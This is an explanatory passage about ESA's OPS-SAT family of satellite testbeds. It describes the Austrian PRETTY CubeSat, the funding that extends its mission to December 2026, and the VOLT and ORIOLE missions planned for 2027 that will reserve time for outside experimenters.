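ESA now uses the name OPS-SAT for a family of missions that reserve time for outside experimenters. It still charges them nothing and promises on its registration page to handle the risk while they learn from failure. The only OPS-SAT mission in operation is PRETTY, an Austrian CubeSat. Experimenters can use its Linux computer, programmable radio and satellite-navigation receiver half of the time. *Austrian PRETTY CubeSat joins ESA OPS-SAT Space Lab under Graz leadership* (Schreiber, 2025) reports that 365,000 euros in new funding extended PRETTY's mission until December 2026.

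Two more testbeds are due for launch in 2027, both mainly for optical communication. ESA's *OPS-SAT VOLT* describes a satellite that has cameras and reprogrammable chips and will give half its time to outside experiments. The United Kingdom, Poland and their industries have invested more than 17 million euros in it. ESA's *OPS-SAT ORIOLE* describes a satellite that will reserve a quarter of its time for such experiments and carry a thermal camera, the kind of instrument Edge Node Lite used to follow the Moon.
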